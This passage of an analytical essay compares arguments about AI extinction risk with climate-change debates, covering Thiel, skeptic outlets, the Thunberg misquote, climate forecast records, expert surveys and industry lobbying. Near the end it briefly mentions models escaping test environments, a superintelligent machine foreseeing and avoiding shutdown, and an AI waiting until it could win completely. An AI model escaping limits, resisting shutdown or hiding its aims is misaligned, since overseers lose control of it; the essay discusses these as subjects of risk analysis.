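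Thiel objects to world government as a response to these dangers, without arguing that the dangers are imaginary. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes him telling the New York Times that people's "default political solution" to existential risks is "one-world governance". He reasons that anyone who wanted to rule the world would therefore "talk about Armageddon nonstop" and offer regulation as the cure. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, adds that Thiel expects such a world state to stagnate and considers AI the only promising way to avoid stagnation. On this view, a treaty against warming and one against superintelligence would be bad for the same reason, even if both dangers were real.

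Thiel and Sam Wolfe have published two essays on the subject in First Things, a conservative religious journal. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow summarizes the first as arguing that Christians should refuse the choice "Antichrist or Armageddon?" by putting their hope in new technology. Farrow objects that the choice is not biblical, since in scripture the Antichrist brings about Armageddon.

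The second essay appeared in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reads it as an attack on people who want to regulate technology and the climate. But the long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) is about Pope Benedict XVI and Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who hoped that a shared ethic would bring world peace. The extract mentions neither AI nor climate, so the lectures are better evidence of how Thiel connects the two. Thiel gave the lectures again near the Vatican in March 2026 and in Nashville that autumn, where guards made the audience hand over pens and paper notebooks, according to Smiley (2026) in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*

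Marc Andreessen linked the two causes earlier, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. In a passage reproduced in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, he claims that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign for six decades" and gives a dozen names for it. The list begins with "existential risk" and "sustainability" and also includes "tech ethics" and "the limits of growth".

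Andreessen asserts in the passage that these ideas belong together but gives no evidence. He also insists that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Elsewhere in the manifesto he praises nuclear fission as a source of zero-emissions energy, so he is not dismissing the climate problem altogether. He argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) treats that as a powerful argument but says he weakened it by adding a list of enemies.

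### Climate skeptics after September 2026

Climate-skeptic outlets took up the comparison within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation post. On September 11, the blog Watts Up With That, a center of climate skepticism, published *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (Worrall, 2026). The article's one-line summary is "Hacking a weak computer system does not equal global doomsday." This objection is about the evidence on AI and does not depend on the comparison with climate change.

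*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), published the same day by the conservative opinion site Issues & Insights, argues directly from past predictions. It opens with three quotations about the end of the world, from Coxon, Thunberg and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. The editors write that they would worry about AI if they had not already heard "countless predictions from 'experts'" about human recklessness.

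Some AI catastrophe advocates have invited the comparison. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, hoped that a 2026 documentary about AI would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'", Al Gore's 2006 film about global warming. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) called that "a glaring warning sign". The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* (2026) mocked Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns about AI, as "the Al Gore of AI".

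### Pinker and Mueller

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, also argues from the history of failed alarms, but he does not count climate change as one of them. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he accepted that people are warming the planet and supported a carbon price and more nuclear power. He also warned that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" sped up the nuclear arms race, and fear of weapons that Iraq did not have helped start a war.

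In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a debate with money at stake, and Pinker declined. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) says that "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." A much longer essay followed in November. Many of Pinker's objections concern AI itself. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists some that Pinker discussed on Shermer's podcast, including ones about whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where estimates of extinction risk come from.

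John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, has spent decades collecting false alarms about national security. His 2010 book *Atomic Obsession* cites the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow's 1960 claim that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. Mueller's examples come from war and terrorism, so they would still be false alarms even if climate scientists were right.

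### What Greta Thunberg posted

Issues & Insights attributes to Thunberg a 2018 forecast that climate change "will wipe out humanity" unless people give up fossil fuels within five years. The words came from someone else and reached her through two news articles.

In January 2018 James Anderson, an atmospheric chemist at Harvard, lectured at the University of Chicago. *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change*, McMahon's Forbes article on the lecture, reports that Anderson called for a World War II-scale transformation of industry within five years and said the chance that any permanent Arctic ice would survive past 2022 was "essentially zero". The article quotes nothing from him about human extinction.

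A month later Grit Post, a small left-wing site that no longer exists, rewrote the story. *Feature Reference Articles 11* (2018), a blog post, preserves much of the text. The Grit Post writer added human extinction to the story and made another serious mistake. McMahon had reported that carbon in the air was at its highest level in 12 million years, but Grit Post wrote that ozone was falling to a level not seen in that time.

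Thunberg posted a link to that article on June 21, 2018, with its first sentence in quotation marks. Lloyd Parry points out in *Greta Thunberg targeted with misleading headlines about deleted tweet* that she was 15 and would not begin her school strike for another two months. She deleted the post in March 2023, and conservative commentators said that her date for the end of the world had passed.

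| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Anderson, as McMahon reported him | Industry must change within five years; permanent Arctic ice will almost certainly be gone after 2022 |
| February 2018 | Grit Post | "Humans Will Go Extinct if We Don't Fix Climate Change by 2023" |
| June 2018 | Thunberg, quoting Grit Post | "A top climate scientist is warning" that humanity will be wiped out unless fossil-fuel use stops within five years |
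| March 2023 | The Post Millennial, a conservative site | Thunberg had deleted a post "saying world will end in 2023" |
| September 2026 | Issues & Insights | Thunberg herself predicted that climate change "will wipe out humanity" without such a change |

Anderson told the Associated Press in 2023 that the extinction claim was "a complete fabrication of what I said". He said he had shown a slide of floating sea ice and remarked that none would remain by 2022 at the current rate of loss. *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023* reports that Full Fact found no video or transcript that could settle the matter. Snopes rated the story about Thunberg's post a "Mixture" because she did delete the post, but it had never said that humanity would end in 2023. O'Rourke (2023), in *Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet*, judged false a claim that she had named June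 21, 2023, as the day it would happen.

A skeptic could fairly criticize Thunberg for spreading a false report, and could also quote the ice forecast, which was wrong in both Anderson's version and McMahon's. Arctic sea ice still covered more than 4 million square kilometers at its smallest in September 2022.

Issues & Insights trimmed two other quotations in the same way. Its editorial begins by saying that Coxon declares AI "can kill us all" by 2030, but later quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could. The editorial also quotes President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world "could use up all the proven reserves of oil" by the end of the 1980s, but leaves out his condition that demand keep rising by 5 percent a year, which it did not.

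Part of the confusion comes from deadlines. James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony made warming front-page news, wrote in 2013 about a young woman who had stopped worrying because people kept saying that disaster was five or ten years away. In an essay that *Feature Reference Articles 11* reprints, he explained that the ten-year limit he gave in 2005 was the time left to change course, and that the damage would come much later. The distinction is sound, but when such a deadline passes, nobody can yet check whether it was correct. If campaigners then announce another, listeners have reason to trust them less.

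The same confusion has begun to appear in the debate about AI. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that the most likely year given by "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, was "about six weeks from now". That estimate was for the arrival of extremely capable AI, but in the passage Pinker quotes at the start of his essay, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

### How well climate projections have done

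People who make this comparison assume that climate forecasts failed. Skeptics mostly quote campaigners and politicians, but since about 1970 scientists have published numerical projections of global temperature that can be compared with thermometer readings.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Each projection combined an assumption about future emissions with a model of how temperature responds to them. As published, 10 of the 17 matched the observed warming. When the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 matched. The corrected figure is a better test of the physics, but the uncorrected one is closer to what a government relying on the forecasts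 would have experienced.

The best-known inaccurate forecast is Hansen's own, from 1988. His middle scenario had the world warming about one and a half times as fast as it did over the next three decades, mainly because he expected methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to increase faster than they did. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 because they also destroy ozone. So Hansen's forecast was too high partly because politicians had acted on a different environmental warning.

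Exxon had no commercial reason to exaggerate warming, and its scientists projected it about as well as academics did. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and judged 63 to 83 percent of them accurate.

Some recent models have done worse. Several prepared for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on warming, heat up too quickly, and the panel relied on other evidence to correct for them. Skeptics such as the physicist Steven Koonin reject the models' record more generally. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2026) trace his argument to Nicola Scafetta and consider Scafetta's method badly wrong. The dispute is over internal variability, the natural swings that make one decade warmer or cooler than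 the long-term trend. A model can get the trend right and still miss a particular decade, so a fair test has to allow for those swings.

Popular claims about climate can depart far from published projections, as they did with Arctic ice. In 2009 Gore cited research suggesting a 75 percent chance that the Arctic would be free of ice in summer within five to seven years, but the ice did not disappear in that time. By contrast, most models in the IPCC's 2007 report had shown the ice shrinking more slowly than satellites observed.

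Climate scientists have also criticized exaggeration in public. After New York magazine ran a long article in 2017 about an uninhabitable Earth, Science Feedback collected scientists' reviews of it in *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on The Uninhabitable Earth*. Daniel Swain of the University of California found that the article focused "almost exclusively on worst case scenarios", and Charles Koven of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that it went "beyond the evidence" in places. Some writing about climate is alarmist, but "alarmist" is a poor description of the temperature projections.

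### What a list of failed prophecies can prove

Most versions of the failed-prophecy argument begin with famine. Defant (2026), in *A Skeptic’s Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, recounts that in 1968 Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation in the 1970s. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock had predicted famine by 1975. New crop varieties and more fertilizer raised harvests faster than population grew. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, includes famine among its main examples of "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong", and puts AI last in the series.

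A list of past panics depends on leaving out the warnings that proved right, such as those from doctors and scientists about cigarettes, asbestos and lead in gasoline. The CSIS commentary even cites a pundit's 2019 forecast of how deadly the next pandemic would be. COVID-19 appeared that year, and the World Health Organization estimates that it led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Other predictions on these lists could still come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI, and observes that civilization is still here. But nuclear war is still possible, and most of the warming that scientists project for this century lies ahead. The essay acknowledges that each prediction "has its own internal reasoning" and needs its own evaluation.

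People have prevented some disasters by acting on warnings. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Anderson, the scientist whom Grit Post misreported, later helped show how the destruction worked, and McMahon notes that Anderson's research contributed to the Montreal Protocol. NASA scientists estimated that without controls on CFCs, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Someone who knew only that the catastrophe never came could easily mistake the warning for a false alarm.

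The Dossier anticipates this reply and calls the alarmists' method "unfalsifiable": if the harm comes they were right, and if it doesn't they prevented it. That objection is fair when nobody can check the claim of prevention, but scientists can check it for ozone. They measured CFCs in the air before and after the treaty, and the ozone layer began to recover as the chemicals declined. The Year 2000 computer bug is a harder case. Programmers fixed many systems beforehand, but countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the alarm was unnecessary.

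Famine falls somewhere between the two. Norman Borlaug, who bred the high-yield wheat, also feared overpopulation, and foundations paid for such research partly because they feared hunger. Ehrlich and the Paddocks deserve little credit for that research. The Paddocks insisted that no remedy could work in time and proposed leaving some countries to starve. Their prediction failed mainly because they underestimated what people would do to prevent famine. An AI catastrophe advocate who thinks disaster is nearly certain could be making the same mistake.

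Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so every past forecast we can examine was wrong or has yet to come true. Suppose people have raised the alarm ten times since 1945, and the chance of extinction really was 10 percent each time. Humanity would still have had a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten (0.9 to the tenth power). If the chance of extinction had been 0.1 percent each time, the chance of surviving all ten would have been 99 percent. Ten false alarms therefore favor the lower estimate by a little less than three to one. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should end up about 74 percent confident in the lower one.

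Humanity's survival after past warnings of catastrophe is weak evidence that such warnings are exaggerated. It may be even weaker because only survivors can look back and count the warnings that failed. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this, and a few argue that survivors can learn nothing from having survived.

The absence of near misses gives skeptics a better argument. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, history should include several that killed a tenth or a half of the world's population, and it includes none. AI catastrophe advocates can reply that their theory predicts few partial disasters, because an AI able to win would have reason to wait until it could win completely. But that prediction makes the theory harder to test before it is too late, and so harder for doubters to accept.

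The Dossier tests a different prediction, Senator Bernie Sanders's warning that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, against studies from Yale and Anthropic that found little effect on unemployment so far. Those studies are useful evidence about today's job market, but they cannot show what will happen by the mid-2030s, and they have no bearing on extinction. The Dossier also calls the job claim "testable right now", then complains a few paragraphs later that AI prophecies are built so that nobody can test them.

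### Whether the remedy is always more state power

Thiel is right that people who fear global dangers often want global rules. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes Yudkowsky's 2025 essay in The Atlantic, which calls for stopping the race to superintelligence "by international treaty, reining in all the companies simultaneously". In Time in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that breaks such an agreement. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether preventing the misuse of dangerous inventions might one day require worldwide surveillance. People who value liberty have reason to find these ideas frightening.

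But the politics of a remedy can't show whether a danger exists. At most, they show that some people had a motive to exaggerate, and the same suspicion applies to their opponents. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Farrow adds that Palantir already gathers the kind of data that an all-powerful state would want. Neither point refutes Thiel, just as a socialist's enthusiasm for climate treaties doesn't refute the physics of carbon dioxide.

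The remedies also vary more than the charge implies. Those for climate change include a carbon tax whose revenue goes back to households, and lighter regulation of nuclear plants, which would reduce the state's role. For AI, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) describes three approaches: existing law, self-regulation by the industry, and comprehensive new rules. Lind prefers existing law, and notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, had both just said that prosecutors could already deal with much of the danger.

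Thiel's prediction about treaties can also be tested against history. The Montreal Protocol, which President Reagan supported, restricts a class of chemicals and set trade penalties for countries that stayed outside it. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and no world government has grown out of it in nearly four decades. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons brought international inspectors into reactors, and it did not lead to a world government either.

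AI would be a harder case because inspectors would have to track computer chips that have many ordinary uses, and the rules might need to tighten as smaller machines became more powerful. Thiel's worry is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent ban on superintelligence than to a limit on carbon dioxide. It is a reason to design an AI treaty narrowly, with limits on what inspectors may see. It would justify having no treaty only if the danger were small, and Thiel's theory of the Antichrist includes no estimate of the danger.

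Yudkowsky's record also does not fit the description of a man "who wants to stop all science". He started his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, and changed his mind when he concluded that nobody knew how to control it. He wants a treaty on that one technology because, as the Atlantic essay puts it, current methods don't give anyone "enough control over how a smart AI would turn out". Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, according to a book about OpenAI that Gizmodo quotes.

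### Whether they are the same people

Trump's claim that the two movements have the same members is true of a few people, including McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Sanders. The Dossier adds the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has warned about both ecological collapse and AI, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, and cited nuclear weapons, climate change and AI among its reasons.

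The Bulletin is a weak example of drifting from scare to scare. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded it in 1945 to warn about dangerous technology, and it has never dropped nuclear war in favor of a newer subject. McKibben explained his signature by citing the climate warnings that governments had ignored. Whether readers think he was applying a lesson or repeating an error will depend on whether they think those warnings were correct, so his signature can't settle the dispute.

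Most leading AI catastrophe advocates never campaigned on climate. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers on machine learning, and Coxon came from inside the laboratories. Yudkowsky's institute was six years old when *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, so he did not turn to AI because alarm about the climate had faded. Many of these advocates are also on bad terms with environmentalists. Toby Ord ranks AI far above climate change as an existential risk, and Émile Torres has accused longtermists of playing down warming. The two sides would be unlikely to argue so much over which catastrophe matters more if they were one movement that had simply changed the subject. The investor David Sacks separately accuses wealthy donors of funding the alarm about AI.

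Failed climate predictions could count against AI warnings only if both came from largely the same people or relied on the same method. The two groups don't overlap much, and climate projections come from physics and measurements, while AI warnings depend on arguments about how trained systems acquire goals, a few years of laboratory tests, and expert judgment. Even if every climate projection since 1970 had been wrong, it would still be an open question whether Anthropic or OpenAI could control a system more capable than its makers. Likewise, accurate temperature projections don't confirm forecasts about AI, and Harris's comparison of an AI documentary to *An Inconvenient Truth* doesn't make the documentary more credible.

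## The comparison of AI-risk skeptics with climate deniers

AI catastrophe advocates also make the climate comparison, with the roles reversed. In their version, scientists have discovered a danger, companies profit from causing it, and the public ignores it. They liken people who doubt the danger from AI to people who denied global warming.

### Tegmark and Russell on denial

The 2021 film *Don't Look Up* follows two astronomers who find a comet on course to destroy humanity and can't get politicians or television hosts to care. Its makers had climate change in mind, but Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought the satire fitted AI even better. His April 2023 TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, presents thirteen common responses to AI risk as remarks about an incoming asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the belief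 that machines can never match human intelligence, and "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" refers to the race with China.

He also answered the distraction charge, writing that refusing to discuss superintelligence because AI has other harms is like refusing to discuss an asteroid because doing so distracts from climate change. The comparison assumes that superintelligence is a real threat, so it will mainly persuade readers who already believe that.

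Tegmark found "superintelligence denial" even among people who work on AI safety. He noted that most AI researchers, including those in safety and ethics, depend on money from technology companies or from philanthropists who made their fortunes in technology. But he thought the denial also had more innocent causes, such as the difficulty of imagining exponential change or of fearing something nobody has experienced.

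Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had drawn the climate parallel earlier. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, reported that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity, but he had asked them only when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away, which Etzioni called beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years", replied with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They were right that a distant danger can still be likely.

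Three years later, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell complained that much effort had gone into "various forms of denial". Some of his examples were very weak, such as the argument that superhuman AI must be safe because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. He took others more seriously, including the idea that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He answered that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen this, and that they might as well plan to beat a champion Go program by "putting stones on the right squares". He suspected that his colleagues denied the risk out of tribalism, an instinct to defend their field against what felt like an attack.

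In his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, named after Al Gore's film, the left-wing Dutch historian Rutger Bregman writes that liberals, journalists and academics now treat AI as the right once treated global warming: "The deniers are us." He says skeptics have retreated from one claim to the next: first that AI only imitates, then that it can't reason, then that no serious business uses it, and then that the revenue is a bubble. Some of those predictions did fail badly. But Bregman's list combines claims by different people. If a linguist doubts that machines think and an investor calls the industry overvalued, neither has retreated from an earlier claim.

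He also applies the phrase "the left's version of climate denial" to people who want to stop building data centers. That would make Senator Bernie Sanders a denier, even though he wants a moratorium partly because he takes the risk of extinction seriously. Others accuse the industry itself of climate denial. In *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies* (Takver, 2026), the writer Adam Becker calls it an "insidious form of climate denial" to say that warming can wait until someone has built a godlike AI.

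### Shapira and Sirota

In 2026 Liron Shapira, a software engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, raised the comparison with David Sirota, an investigative journalist and former speechwriter for Sanders. They spoke on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates, in an episode titled *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*. Sirota helped devise the film's story, but the director, Adam McKay, wrote the screenplay.

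Shapira told Sirota, "I'm in the position of the scientists from 'Don't Look Up'", and said he was passing on a message from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sirota agreed that the warning should be "front of mind right now". He said he felt as if he were inside his own film when the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. He found the idea of superintelligence terrifying because humans have treated less intelligent species badly, but as a non-technologist he didn't feel qualified to judge how real the prospect was.

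Sirota was more suspicious of predictions about job losses. He said technology companies predict huge losses partly to show investors how powerful the product is, and that "the people selling it are not trustworthy". He did not apply that suspicion to the extinction warnings, many of which he heard from scientists rather than from people selling AI.

Shapira then asked Sirota for his probability of doom. Sirota said he was ultimately not a "doomer", since humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 80 years without blowing up the world. Shapira answered that a world about to destroy itself would also have a history of close calls. Sirota later put his probability at "way higher than 10%", but did not say how much of it came from AI.

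Even so, Sirota kept climate change at the top of his list of problems, because people need a livable planet before anything else, and said that AI was "obviously up there". When Shapira asked him to guess what would have caused humanity's extinction if it happened by 2100, he chose nuclear war. He said he might have chosen AI a few weeks earlier, but the conflict with Iran had changed his mind. It is reasonable that his top priority differs from his guess about extinction, since climate change can do immense damage without ending the species.

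Shapira considers climate change "a relatively easy problem" because solar, wind and geothermal power can replace fossil fuels. He argued that AI has no replacement. He uses it daily in his own work, armies want it, and everyone will want to build more. Sirota called this a "vexing problem" and pointed to the limits governments have put on nuclear weapons.

The contrast is weaker than Shapira made it sound. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy even though substitutes exist, and emissions from steel, cement and long flights remain hard to cut. Existing AI is also a partial substitute for superintelligence. Shapira told Sirota that today's systems do more good than harm, and a ban on more powerful ones would let him keep using them. But today's systems could not replace the military advantage a country might expect from developing more powerful ones.

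Shapira wanted the film to be about AI, but Sirota declined to tie it to any one danger. He said it was about whether a society can still focus on what matters, and that losing this ability frightened him more than the technology did. On that reading, the story fits any serious warning that people ignore, so it can't help anyone decide which warnings are serious. The film also leaves out the hardest question, how likely the danger is, because its astronomers can calculate the comet's path and put the chance of impact at 99.78 percent.

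### How far experts agree

Most studies of climate consensus have measured agreement that people are causing global warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined 11,944 abstracts of climate papers. About two-thirds stated no position on the cause, and of the rest, 97 percent attributed warming to humans. In 2021 Krista Myers and colleagues published a survey of almost 2,800 Earth scientists. Ninety-one percent said the planet was warming mostly because of human activity, and so did every respondent who had published at least 20 recent papers on climate.

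*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2025), reports the closest equivalent for AI, a survey of almost exactly the same size. In October 2023 the team invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part, or 15 percent of those invited. Each participant received one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The last column shows how many gave a probability of 10 percent or more.

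| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause such an outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of participants gave very high figures. The second row is higher than the first, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. This suggests that many participants had no settled estimate and responded to the wording. Their dates were inconsistent in the same way. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of outperforming them in every occupation only by 2116.

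Several researchers rejected the survey's premises. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who read the questions and declined to answer because many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and regretted it, because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major funders of AI-safety work, funded the survey. Katja Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. She and her colleagues also report that only about a tenth of participants had thought extensively about the effects of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a cause to promote probably didn't dominate the sample.

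O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different question and got a seemingly opposite answer. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6 percent, and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation came first. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology.

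The two surveys are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. In Grace's survey, too, false information was the most widespread concern, and 86 percent said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Neither survey shows anything like the agreement on warming. Of Grace's participants, 70 percent wanted society to give AI-safety research higher priority, but 55 percent attributed people's fears about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

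Comparing "97 percent" with "5 percent" is also unfair, because the first is the share of papers that accept that humans cause global warming and the second is an estimate of the probability of a future event. Climate scientists disagree more about forecasts. In 2024 the Guardian asked 380 senior contributors to IPCC reports how hot the world would get this century. Seventy-seven percent expected at least 2.5°C of warming, and only 6 percent thought countries would hold it to 1.5°C. But those forecasts differ by a few degrees, and much of the difference comes from uncertainty about what governments will do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

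That paper reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues also found that participants who had thought more about AI risk considered extremely bad outcomes more likely. AI catastrophe advocates can point out that agreement on warming also rises with expertise. The pattern is harder to interpret for AI, because people who already fear a catastrophe are the most likely to spend years studying it. Climate scientists were drawn to their field by questions about oceans, ice and weather, and most did not expect disaster when they entered it.

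Tegmark claimed that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, rounding up from 48 percent in the 2022 survey from the same series. When the team repeated the question in 2023, the share was 38 percent.

A person who rejects human-caused warming contradicts nearly every climate specialist, but about four in ten of the AI researchers Grace surveyed put the risk from AI below 5 percent. Most AI researchers would neither call the danger absurd nor share Yampolskiy's near-certainty.

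The survey is three years old, and its participants underestimated the speed of progress. They expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but Bregman wrote in 2026 that it had already solved problems that had stumped researchers for decades. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't show whether the participants also underestimated the danger.

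### Two rising curves

Bregman compares Gore's famous graph of carbon dioxide with one he finds "even scarier", from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR's graph shows the length of coding tasks that an AI can complete alone, measured by how long a skilled person would take. By Bregman's figures, this rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in 2026, more than a thousandfold.

The AI curve is steeper, but the carbon dioxide curve is alarming because physicists can explain what the gas does. They have measured in laboratories how it absorbs heat, and they can distinguish its effect from that of a brighter sun, which would warm the upper atmosphere as well as the surface. Instead the upper atmosphere has cooled. METR's curve, which tracks the length of coding tasks AI can complete, shows that AI is becoming more capable. It does not measure a system's goals, and whether a more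 capable system would turn against people depends on those goals.

For that step, Russell relied on the familiar argument about shutdown, that "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". He meant machines that pursue a fixed objective. Developers instead train today's language models on human text and then reward some kinds of behavior, so only experiments can show how far his argument applies to them. The escapes from test environments in July 2026 are evidence that models will sometimes break through limits while pursuing a task. This is physical evidence of a kind, but it comes from a few years of observation, and no one has a theory for calculating a probability of extinction from it.

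### Who pays for doubt

Companies funded some climate denial. Exxon's scientists projected warming accurately, while the company helped pay for groups that disputed it. In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, with members from Exxon and Chevron, drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognized "uncertainties in climate science". The tobacco industry had set the pattern for this strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recounts that cigarette executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to ask for more research rather than directly dispute the findings about smoking.

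AI companies have done nearly the reverse. Three of their chief executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, and one of them, Sam Altman, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026) reports that Russell thinks the leaders of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers. Kayser-Bril accepts that they stress extinction, but regards this as a trick to draw attention away from present harms, a charge discussed in the next section. Even if that is true, the companies are publicizing the danger rather than casting doubt on it.

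Meta came closest to the oil companies' position. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal that fears of an existential threat were "complete B.S." But he argued this under his own name, and no leaked document shows that Meta's researchers had privately concluded the opposite. Such a document made Exxon's case so damaging. AI companies' research grants could also bias academics, as Tegmark suspected, though he included safety researchers among the recipients.

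The industry's behavior looks more like climate delay, in which people accept the problem but justify doing little or acting later. OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In the talk *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, Carson, a former Democratic congressman who now works on AI regulation, says the race with China has become the strongest argument against guardrails, much as Americans used China's emissions as a reason not to cut their own.

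### Denial or disagreement

Skeptics can object that the comparison assumes what they dispute. Denial means refusing to accept something established, so calling a skeptic a denier assumes that AI threatens humanity. Etzioni came close to this objection in his 2016 answer to Dafoe and Russell, when he wrote that scientists should assess statements about AI risk "based on data". Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) raised a related objection to Tegmark's campaign, that a disaster people can imagine will not necessarily happen.

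The objection succeeds against the label "denial", but not against everything Russell wrote under it. He answered his opponents' arguments one at a time, and the label doesn't affect the merit of those answers. He was also right that some people dismiss the danger without giving reasons. One of his examples was a report by a panel of AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible and offered no evidence. "Denial" is a fair description of that habit. LeCun, however, argued that machines will lack an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Experiments can test that claim, so "denial" is a poor description of his position.

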